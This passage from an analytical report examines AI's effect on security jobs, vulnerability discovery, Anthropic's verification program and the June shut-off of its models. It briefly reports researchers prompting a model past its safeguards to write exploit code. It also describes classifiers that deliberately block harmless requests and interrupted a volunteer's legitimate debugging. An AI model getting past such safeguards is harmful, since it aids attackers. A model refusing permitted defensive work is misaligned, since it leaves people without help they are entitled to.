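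Barracuda also asked only whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so a bank that left one post vacant counts as much as a provider that closed an entire night shift. The 56 percent is a share of organizations and can't be converted into a number of jobs. Half of the respondents also said their security teams had to support expanding digital operations without additional resources, which suggests many employers are not using the savings to enlarge their teams.

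The Australian results have drawn attention because they are worse for beginners. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), reported at the end of October that 64 percent of Australian respondents had seen reductions linked to AI. The reductions affected entry-level jobs at 45 percent of the organizations and senior roles at 33 percent. Those figures total 78 percent, so if both cover all respondents, at least 14 percent of the organizations reported cuts at both levels.

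These figures are the answers of the 200 Australians in Barracuda's sample, not the results of a separate Australian study. In a random sample of that size, chance alone could shift each figure by about seven points. Information Age opened its article by saying that 45 percent of Australian firms had replaced entry-level security workers with AI. Further down, the article gives the same 45 percent as the share of organizations where the job cuts affected entry-level roles. That is a weaker claim, since an employer might cut a junior post before any software has taken over the work, either to pay for an AI product or because it expects to need fewer people later.

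A SANS survey of more than 900 security leaders and human resources professionals found a pattern closer to the Australian one. According to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), only 39 percent of organizations reported no AI-related reductions in roles. Entry-level security analysts were affected most often, at 32 percent. SANS also reported that 74 percent of security teams were changing their size or role structure because of AI.

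Among organizations with such changes, SOC and security analyst roles were reduced most, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. SANS describes these as entry-level positions. That fits many SOC analysts but fewer incident responders, who often have prior experience. Some of the cuts that SANS counts as harm to beginners may therefore have affected mid-career workers.

Other surveys suggest the opposite, at least for technical jobs as a whole. The Linux Foundation (2026) reported that the organizations it surveyed credited AI with a net hiring effect of +26 percent in 2025, and that AI was creating both technical and entry-level jobs. The foundation offers training and certifications, and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Its *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) was less positive, putting the net effect on entry-level technical positions at -3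 percent, even though 48 percent of organizations were understaffed in cybersecurity. These figures illustrate how a shortage of security staff can exist alongside weak hiring of beginners.

CyberEdge Group surveyed 1,200 security practitioners in 17 countries for its 2026 report, and 80 percent thought AI would eventually reduce their departments' workforce. BriefGlance's *AI's Dual Threat* adds that 46 percent of those who expected cuts thought they would begin within two years. That is about 37 percent of everyone surveyed.

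The surveys also differ in their respondents and questions. ISC2 found that headcount grew in 2025, while most of Barracuda's respondents reported reductions linked to AI by autumn 2026. Both can be accurate, since the studies cover different periods and a company can cut two junior jobs and add three senior ones in the same year. None of these surveys counted jobs, which would be necessary to measure the overall change for beginners.

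### Job postings and official projections

Cisco's report comes closer to a count. It takes job postings on Indeed in the G7 countries and sorts them by whether the title contains a word such as "senior" or "junior". It then compares each half-year with the same months a year earlier.

| Job title | Share of postings | Growth, April–September 2025 | Growth, October 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
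| Senior | 6.7% | +46.1% | +65.0% |
| Junior | 0.7% | -0.6% | +5.9% |
| All security postings | 100% | +6.8% | +9.5% |

Cisco emphasizes the large contrast between senior and junior titles, but 92.6 percent of postings carried neither. If the shares in the table describe the earlier period, the overall growth rate implies that these ordinary postings grew by about 5.5 percent. Junior postings grew at almost the same rate. The figures show a boom in senior titles and no sign of a collapse in junior ones.

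The junior group is also so small that it may be a poor guide to beginners' jobs. Many people start in jobs titled just "SOC analyst", which made up 12 percent of postings. If an employer started requiring three years of experience for such a job without changing its title, the analysis would miss it. The same advertisement may also stay online for months or never lead to a hire.

Job requirements appear to be rising. The share of security postings that ask for AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2 to 28.5 percent. When Cisco asked security leaders what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49 percent chose hands-on experience with AI agents. Few graduates can get that experience before their first job except through a course or a home project. These demands make entry harder even where AI has not taken over beginners' tasks.

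Official projections are more reassuring. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has for years expected jobs for information security analysts to grow quickly. But its projections cover the whole occupation, so they could prove correct even if nearly all the new jobs went to experienced people. The current set, published in 2025, also predates the models in the CVP.

Anthropic compared the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job growth projections for 2024 to 2034 with its own measure of how much of each occupation's work people were already doing with Claude. For every additional ten percentage points of such work, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. This relationship is slight and covers all occupations, and it isn't a forecast for security jobs. Anthropic also noted that past government projections had been right about direction but were little better than extending earlier trends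 in a straight line.

### Anthropic's own junior hires

Ten days after it expanded the CVP, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its staff handed more work to AI agents. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

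Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the full report's finding that juniors' share of technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent since early 2025, and their share of all technical staff from 21 to 14 percent. Some news accounts give the 27 percent figure as nearly 30, apparently by rounding up. The figures cover technical staff in general, such as software engineers and researchers, with no separate result for security.

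A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer people. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the total. If the company had started with 100 employees, about 13 would have been junior technical staff. After growing to 300, it would have about 24. The time periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic very probably employs more junior technical people than before.

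The number of new junior hires is less certain. If their share drops from 27 to 9 percent, the number stays the same only if technical hiring triples, and Anthropic said only that technical hiring had kept growing. Most employers are not growing nearly that fast. A security company with steady hiring that made the same change would hire one beginner for every three it used to hire.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI caused the shift. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI, and most managers said they were looking for different skills. Postings for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, just before managers in core technical teams began to discuss falling demand for junior staff. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that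 the number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. The researchers' sources included employment records, usage data, hiring scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews.

That comparison between roles is more persuasive than the company-wide trend because all the roles belong to one employer with one budget, but it leaves other explanations open. A company that triples in a year needs people who can work without much supervision, and a famous company can attract experienced applicants whom a regional security firm could not. Managers at an AI company may also be quicker than others to credit AI for a decision.

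Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's interviews with outside researchers who questioned the report. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that no outside auditor had assessed the results and that Anthropic was writing as a company that wanted to sell shares. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market as soon as November. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to move software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

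Posada's objection is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation. Investors may like a company whose software lets it grow with fewer junior staff, so a result that seems embarrassing can also help a sale. The objection is a weaker reason to doubt the hiring shares, which come from personnel records. Baker accepted that the shift was happening and criticized the policy.

Anthropic listed measures to protect its current employees, including stock ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk and moves to new roles. It acknowledged that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

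### Separating AI from other causes

Junior hiring in technology was weak before AI agents could do much office work. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm SignalFire that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies has fallen by about 65 percent since 2019. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, and the period since 2019 also includes the pandemic, a hiring surge, rising interest rates and large layoffs, so the 65 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

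US government figures pose the same problem. S&P Global (2025) reported that employers in the information sector, which includes technology companies, hired 72,000 people in October 2025, nearly 44 percent fewer than in January 2022. Monthly layoffs had risen from 20,000 at the start of 2024 to 48,000. S&P Global judged AI's overall effect on jobs to be small so far, but concentrated in technology and in entry-level positions.

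Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that conditions in AI-exposed job markets had worsened before ChatGPT appeared, and that its launch didn't coincide with any major increase in job losses. Frank also mentioned cuts to pandemic-era hiring and "AI-washing", in which managers credit AI for layoffs they might have made anyway. AI-washing would inflate the cuts attributed to AI in surveys such as Barracuda's, where employers give the reason for a cut.

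Economists try to get around this by comparing groups of workers who should be affected about equally by everything except AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) does so using monthly payroll records for individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. With shocks to each firm accounted for, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

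A simplified example shows how the researchers allow for a firm's shocks. A company has 100 young workers in jobs that AI could largely do and 100 in jobs that it could not. Sales fall, and the first group shrinks to 76 while the second shrinks to 90. The researchers compare 76 with 90, a relative decline of about 16 percent, rather than attributing all 24 jobs lost in the first group to AI, because a weak year would probably have eliminated about ten of them anyway. The comparison therefore removes most of the effect of a company-wide budget cut.

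Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same result when they left out technology firms, so the end of that industry's hiring boom can't be the whole explanation. The result also held when they left out occupations that people can do remotely. This suggests that offshoring isn't the whole explanation either, since work that people can do from home can often be done from another country. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assists the worker.

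If security follows the same pattern, first-line triage is more at risk than incident response, since software can close a routine alert by itself but usually assists a responder in a crisis. But the researchers did not report a separate result for security analysts. The check on remote work is also less reassuring for a SOC, where most of the work happens on a screen and a team in a cheaper country can take over the night shift. Offshoring, rather than AI, could still explain a loss of security jobs.

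The comparison within a firm can't rule out every other cause either. An employer may cut exposed jobs more deeply in a bad year because it hired too many people for them in 2021. Any slowdown in software work may also hit new graduates first, since firms generally find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

A paper from the US Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired*, examined interest rates and estimated that unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. It found no evidence that these changes explain the rapid decline in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. It also found that job gains for early-career workers dropped suddenly, relative to those for older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT was released.

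That sudden drop is hard to interpret. Few employers could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release, so some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, or something else may have changed at the same time. The drop is also hard to reconcile with Frank's finding that exposed jobs were already in trouble. Both results may be partly right if an earlier slowdown got worse for young people after 2022.

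Anthropic's March study found a weaker sign in a US household survey. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14 percent lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall. The researchers pointed out that the young people might have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

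They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and in July Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market as a whole. Beginners could still be struggling to find security jobs, because a graduate who gives up on security and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who enrolls in a master's program isn't counted in the labor force.

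Beginners had trouble getting into security even before AI agents could close alerts, as employers were asking them for experience. In its 2024 workforce study, ISC2 estimated that the world needed 10.2 million security workers, but warned that there were too few entry points for newcomers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that new cybersecurity postings were already falling in many countries.

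Regulation may have made junior security jobs even harder to get. In the 2026 SANS survey, 95 percent of organizations reported that regulations significantly affected their hiring, up from 40 percent the year before. Regardless of what its software can do, a company that must prove to an auditor that its staff are qualified has a reason to prefer certified and experienced applicants.

Together, the payroll and census studies make it likely that AI has caused some of the weakness in junior hiring across exposed occupations, but they don't establish how large its effect is in security. The Barracuda and SANS surveys make it plausible that some security employers have cut junior posts because of AI, although both rely on respondents' own explanations.

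No data can yet isolate the effect of Anthropic's October programs. The payroll records end more than a year before the programs began, and Cisco's postings end in March 2026, before even Project Glasswing. Many employers plan their hiring a year ahead, so a security team's decision in November may not affect its headcount until well into 2027. The team may also have been using generally available models for alert triage all along.

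A later study could use the delays in approving Red Team Access to compare hiring at firms admitted early with hiring at similar firms still waiting for approval. This would be fairer than comparing participants with companies that never applied, because both groups of applicants would have wanted the models. The results would mostly concern penetration testers.

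## The hope that automation will relieve overloaded defenders

Security professionals who welcome automation often point to work that nobody is doing. A team that receives 1,000 alerts a day and has time for 300 will ignore the rest or close them after a glance. It probably also has known flaws it hasn't had time to fix. They argue that a tool that takes over the routine work doesn't replace anyone, because the team still has plenty to do.

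### The case for automating routine work

Slow patching is the easiest part of the case to document. Alspach (2026) wrote in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies can take weeks or months to patch a vulnerability after its disclosure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. An attacker who reads about a flaw on the day it is disclosed can use it until the system is patched.

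Routine work also wears people out, which fits the complaints in the Abnormal AI survey. The fatigue is a security risk too, because an analyst who has closed 200 harmless alerts by the end of a night shift is more likely to close the next one without checking it properly.

Attackers are automating too. The central national security risk, according to IAPS, is that defenders will fall behind because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers. Criminals, for example, can use a new tool without the testing a bank must do before letting one near its payment system.

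Small organizations may have the most to gain. A rural water utility or a software project with two volunteers would never have hired a malware analyst, so AI can't replace one there. One partner quoted on Anthropic's April page about Project Glasswing hoped that AI would help every maintainer, "not just those who can afford expensive security teams". But someone still has to act on what the tool reports, and in a small organization that person usually has another job.

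Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank notice and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the transfer approved. Companies pick their successes for such updates, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but $1.5 million would pay several analysts for a year.

### How an AI tool handles an alert

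The routine work is mostly reading logs (the records computers keep of what happened on them), triaging alerts, reproducing reported flaws, and writing all of it up for colleagues, managers and customers. To reproduce a flaw, analysts set up the affected software and check whether the attack works.

Take the alert about an employee who logs in from two countries within an hour. An AI tool connected to the company's systems might deal with it like this:

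1. The tool receives the alert, with the employee's name, the times and the two internet addresses.
2. It looks up the addresses. One may belong to a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another location and so makes the user appear to be abroad.
3. It retrieves the employee's logins from the past month and checks whether the same laptop made both of these.
4. It searches for signs of a break-in after the second login, such as a new rule that forwards the employee's email to an outside address.
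5. It weighs the explanations. A familiar laptop and a known VPN point to a false alarm. An unknown device and a new forwarding rule point to a stolen password.
6. It closes the alert or passes it to a person, depending on what the employer allows, and writes a short note listing the evidence.

A person doing the same job spends much of the time opening one system after another and copying names and addresses between them, which the tool does in seconds. The judgment in the fifth step is harder because an attacker who has stolen the password may be using the same VPN.

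Reproducing a reported flaw takes longer. The tool has to build the right version of the software on an isolated machine, run the attack and see whether the program crashes or leaks data. It then has to work out whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. A request to do this can look like hacking, so the CVP makes more difference here than in any other routine task.

### Fewer people, or more work done?

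People who welcome automation and people who fear for jobs can agree on everything so far but disagree about what happens once the work is cheaper. Some arithmetic with illustrative numbers helps to show where they differ.

A large SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day, and an analyst needs 10 minutes for each. That is about 167 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The SOC then buys a tool that closes 80 percent of the alerts. To check the tool's work, analysts review one in ten of the 800 closed alerts at five minutes each, which takes a little under seven hours. The other 200 alerts still take 10 minutes each, or about 33 hours. The total is now 40 hours, or five shifts.

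An average alert used to take 10 minutes of human time and now takes 2.4, so the SOC would need all its old staff only if the number of alerts roughly quadrupled.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Human hours per day | Growth in alerts that would keep all staff busy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 4.2 times |
| The 200 remaining alerts are the hard ones and take 20 minutes each | 73 | 2.3 times |
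| The tool closes only half the alerts | 88 | 1.9 times |
| Analysts check every alert the tool closes | 100 | 1.7 times |

In every row the SOC needs fewer hours for the same alerts, but the savings depend on how much the employer checks. An employer that checks everything saves 40 percent of the hours, while one that checks a tenth saves 76 percent but accepts a greater risk that an alert about a real attack stays closed.

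The calculation also assumes that people were investigating all 1,000 alerts before, which an overloaded team could not do. Suppose the SOC had five analysts on duty each day. They had time for 240 alerts and ignored 760. With the tool, the same five people can cover all 1,000, and nobody is surplus. If the SOC had ten analysts on duty, they covered 480 alerts before, and five of them could now cover all 1,000.

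On these numbers, a team that was investigating less than about a quarter of its alerts can use AI to catch up without losing anyone, while a better-staffed team would clear its queue and have more people than it needs. Some forum commenters may be relieved and others worried because their employers staff their teams differently.

A managed security provider could also take on four times as many customers. A single provider can do this by winning business from its rivals, but the industry as a whole can do it only if many companies that now have no monitoring start paying for it.

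### The bottleneck between finding and fixing flaws

Vulnerability work is where the evidence for more work is strongest, because AI has sped up one step and left the later ones behind. The day after Anthropic expanded the CVP, experts in Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, called remediation the real bottleneck. Anthropic itself said much the same when it launched the Cyber Mission. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November it looked like this:

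| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

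Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. The firms have processed about one in six findings. Nobody has had time to report some of the flaws that they or Anthropic have confirmed. In October, the company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

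Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes, with 15 new ones between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, checked these numbers against the dashboard. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. The recent pace was also higher than 15 by that broader measure. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted 421 patched flaws in early September, so maintainers had patched about 208 more by November. That is still one patch for every 57 new findings.

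Many of those findings won't need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, got five findings from Mythos in May, all marked as confirmed. After hours of checking, one was left, a low-severity vulnerability. By early November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 34 that were public, of which the curl project had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

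Curl had therefore rejected three-quarters of the reports it had judged, while Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2 percent. The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic's covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed and counts a bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Curl has also had years of scrutiny, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects. But maintainers spend time on invalid reports as well as valid ones.

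According to Garrity, a maintainer has to work out whether a finding is a real vulnerability or just a bug, whether an attacker can reach that part of the program, whether someone has already reported it, and whether the project ever promised to protect against it. Checking for earlier reports is becoming more important. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and well over 1,600 in November, and Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

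Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, which lets it spend less effort on each one. It made the change because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI scanning service that cross-checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before telling the maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The publisher has an interest in making that comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to follow up than 5,000. Still, the result fits the complaint from maintainers, who want fewer, better reports.

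Large companies are coping better than volunteers, but they are still under strain. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company rushed to fix the bugs the model had found. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn.

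Customers then have to install each of those patches, which means finding the affected machines, testing the patch and choosing a time when the system can be down. Poireault's magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, companies typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. With five times as many patches to install, they won't get faster unless they automate the installation or put more people on it.

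All this work may not create many jobs. If a reviewer needed four hours per finding, which is only a guess, the 31,590 findings that the outside firms have not reviewed would take about 126,000 hours, or a year's work for around 70 people. Open-source volunteers could not do that much work, but 70 jobs would be a tiny addition to a profession that employs millions.

Much of the work also falls on unpaid people. In April, Anthropic promised $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations, in addition to the usage credits. Only the donations can pay someone to deal with the findings that the credits produce. Anthropic said in June that it was talking to third parties about scaling up review and patching, which could mean paid work.

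### More attacks, mostly of a familiar kind

More attacks would also give defenders more to do. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organizations on security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are combining software frameworks built for red teams with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The framework the agency now sees most often is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October.

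These frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than a human attacker, and they are cheap enough to run against many targets at once. A forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the frameworks exploit, and it believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. At that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are easier to reconcile if attackers are mostly using old openings, such as forgotten keys, rather than the flaws that Mythos and similar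 models have just found.

That affects the kind of work the attacks create. Finding old keys, closing unused connections and installing overdue patches is unglamorous, and much of it suits either automation or a beginner with some supervision. The frameworks also set off a lot of alerts. This differs from the fourfold growth in the staffing example because 500 alerts from one clumsy intruder are a single incident, and AI tools are supposed to be good at grouping them.

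Defenders can't yet automate everything that attackers can, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) pointed out in September. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital can't let an agent crash its own. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defense is not yet mature enough to rely on. Until it is, more attacks should mean more work for people.

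The NCSC raised its warning again on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, in which the testers had not planted any flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Companies that now take weeks to patch will need more people or more automation, and probably both.

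None of this is quantified. "A marked rise" could mean 20 percent or 200 percent, so readers can't tell from it whether demand for defenders is growing faster than the amount of work each one can do.

### Nine times the work with the same staff

Frederic Bull, security officer at Gremlin, told Zorz (2026) in *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* that the team had handled just over nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. Gremlin sells software that tests how well computer systems withstand failures. Bull does not think more staff is the answer to the risks AI brings, and says hiring now favors people with enough experience to notice when an AI system is confidently wrong.

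Both sides can cite this example. The team's workload grew ninefold and nobody had to leave, as the optimists predicted. But the team handled the extra work without adding any posts, and beginners are at a disadvantage when it does hire.

No one can say how many jobs AI prevented at Gremlin, and the number could be several or none. Without AI, nine times the work would in theory have needed nine times the people, but no company would have hired that many. Gremlin would have dealt with the worst vulnerabilities and left the rest, as overloaded teams have always done.

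A ninefold rise from 20 vulnerabilities a year also means something different than one from 2,000. Handling a vulnerability can mean fixing it or deciding within a minute that it doesn't affect the company. If AI scanners are producing more reports that can be dismissed that quickly, part of the increase is AI clearing work that AI created. This is also one company's account of its own success, and few security officers give interviews about tools that didn't help.

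Even with those reservations, the example matters because growth that large could cancel out a large gain in productivity. Other measures have grown less. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers, who review exploit code published online, had looked at more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, 87 percent of the total for 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end about 40 percent above 2025. If AI had cut a team's hours per item by three-quarters, a 40 percent increase in items would still leave the team with too little to do.

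The evidence suggests that roughly the same number of people will get more work done. I expect job cuts mainly on teams that were already keeping up with their queues.

### How much of the new work matters

More findings justify more staff only if they make someone safer. The best-known evidence that they don't is Garrity's count of exploited flaws, which stood at two of 300 in late September. By 9 November Garrity had counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing, and still only two had been exploited, less than half a percent.

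One possible explanation is that the findings pose little danger. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers know better than a model how people use their software, but they may also be biased in its favor.

Good patching would also keep the number of exploited flaws low. Maintainers often publish a flaw only once a fix is ready, so someone who reads about it can attack only users who haven't installed the fix. If the project worked perfectly, no flaws would be exploited, and a critic could cite that as proof that the flaws had never mattered.

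The flaws have also not been public for long. Garrity's count grew by 142 in about six weeks, so nearly a third of the 442 were recent additions. Attackers may still exploit them, particularly on systems that stay unpatched for years. VulnCheck can also record an attack only after someone notices it, and careful intruders try to avoid detection.

Two cases are too few for a precise rate, since by chance there could easily have been none or five. Attackers use only a small minority of published vulnerabilities, whoever found them, so a low percentage is normal. One of the two, in the publishing system Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The fact that the other 440 went unused is little help to the sites affected.

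A fairer test would compare these flaws with human-discovered flaws of the same severity and age in similar software. If attackers used the human-discovered flaws much more often, that would suggest AI is finding less dangerous ones. Raw totals are a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks vulnerability reports, limits its analysis to 21 well-known organizations because reports from less reputable sources are too noisy.

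As KIberblick points out, VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. It therefore benefits when customers believe that most findings can wait. It also sees only the public part of the record.

An employer with a few analyst hours to spare would probably do more good by using them to look for forgotten keys and unprotected connections than to verify another low-severity report. The attacks that the NCSC described came through those keys and connections, which are not included in a count of newly discovered software flaws.

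## The worry about depending on a few AI companies

A team that relies on automation for much of its work is vulnerable when the tool stops. If a SOC's five analysts rely on an AI tool to cover 1,000 alerts a day, an outage would again leave 760 of them unread. An employer that had already cut staff because of the tool would have no spare analysts to call in.

Teams that depend on an AI provider face risks besides outages. The provider's rules can block their work, its prices can rise, and attackers can break into the provider. Anthropic had a case of each in 2026, though the one involving price was mild.

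### The shut-off in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share one underlying model, but only a small number of Glasswing partners got the Mythos version. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order using its powers over exports.

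Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which service came back:

| Who lost service | When it returned |
|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own products, worldwide | 1 July, after 19 days |
| Users of Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | "As quickly as possible" after 1 July |
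| A set of US organizations using Mythos 5 | After the government approved it on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 | Anthropic was still arranging this with the government on 30 June |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order did not affect any of its other models. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest public model before Fable.

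The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which Techdirt describes as one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards, getting it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that these were minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

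The shut-off probably did little direct harm to security teams, because the models were three days old and hardly anyone could have rebuilt a SOC around them within a working week. The shut-off is more worrying as a precedent. No customer had broken a rule or received any notice, and Anthropic could not have prevented the interruption by running its computers better. Many more teams have had access to Mythos models since October, so a similar order would now interrupt more work.

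Teams outside the United States have more reason to worry than American ones. In June everyone lost access because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. If it learns to do so, it could obey the next order by cutting off only foreign users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A security firm with analysts in Warsaw and Boston might have to plan for losing access only in Warsaw.

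The government lifted the controls after Anthropic made several commitments, including to help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### Safeguards that stop legitimate work

Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which meant more interruptions for customers who had no part in the dispute.

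Some of these interruptions are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless, and it calls this band a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually gets only those requests through. A wider margin makes the model safer, but it also makes the model refuse legitimate users more often. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

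Sebastian van de Meer, a German administrator who reports security flaws in his spare time, triggered the safeguards on 26 September. His *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 broke off an answer mid-session and the older Opus 4.8 took over. He had not been planning anything offensive. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracking down a bug in the operating system FreeBSD.

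He says this may be because the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own words would not. This is awkward for defenders, whose files are full of attack code and suspicious commands. Users can turn off the automatic switch to an older model, but then a block pauses the conversation.

Van de Meer applied to the CVP the same day, under the single-tier version that preceded the October expansion. He showed a photo ID, described his work and submitted his blog and public profiles as evidence. He did not object to these checks, and wrote that the knowledge he uses to report a flaw would also let someone exploit it and that he would have been more worried if Anthropic had no such barrier.

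The blocks have since become less frequent on one line of models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they count blocks without showing how many were mistakes. They also don't apply to Opus 5.5, the model that interrupted van de Meer. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing by design, so people who do that work need the CVP however accurate the classifier becomes.

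### What approved users agree to

Approval for the CVP brings its own conditions. Besides showing a photo ID, an individual may have to take a live selfie. An organization files a single application through the owner or administrator of its account, and approval does not carry over to its other accounts. Anthropic also requires organizations to confirm that they have certain security controls, which differ by tier:

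| Tier | Controls the organization must confirm |
|---|---|
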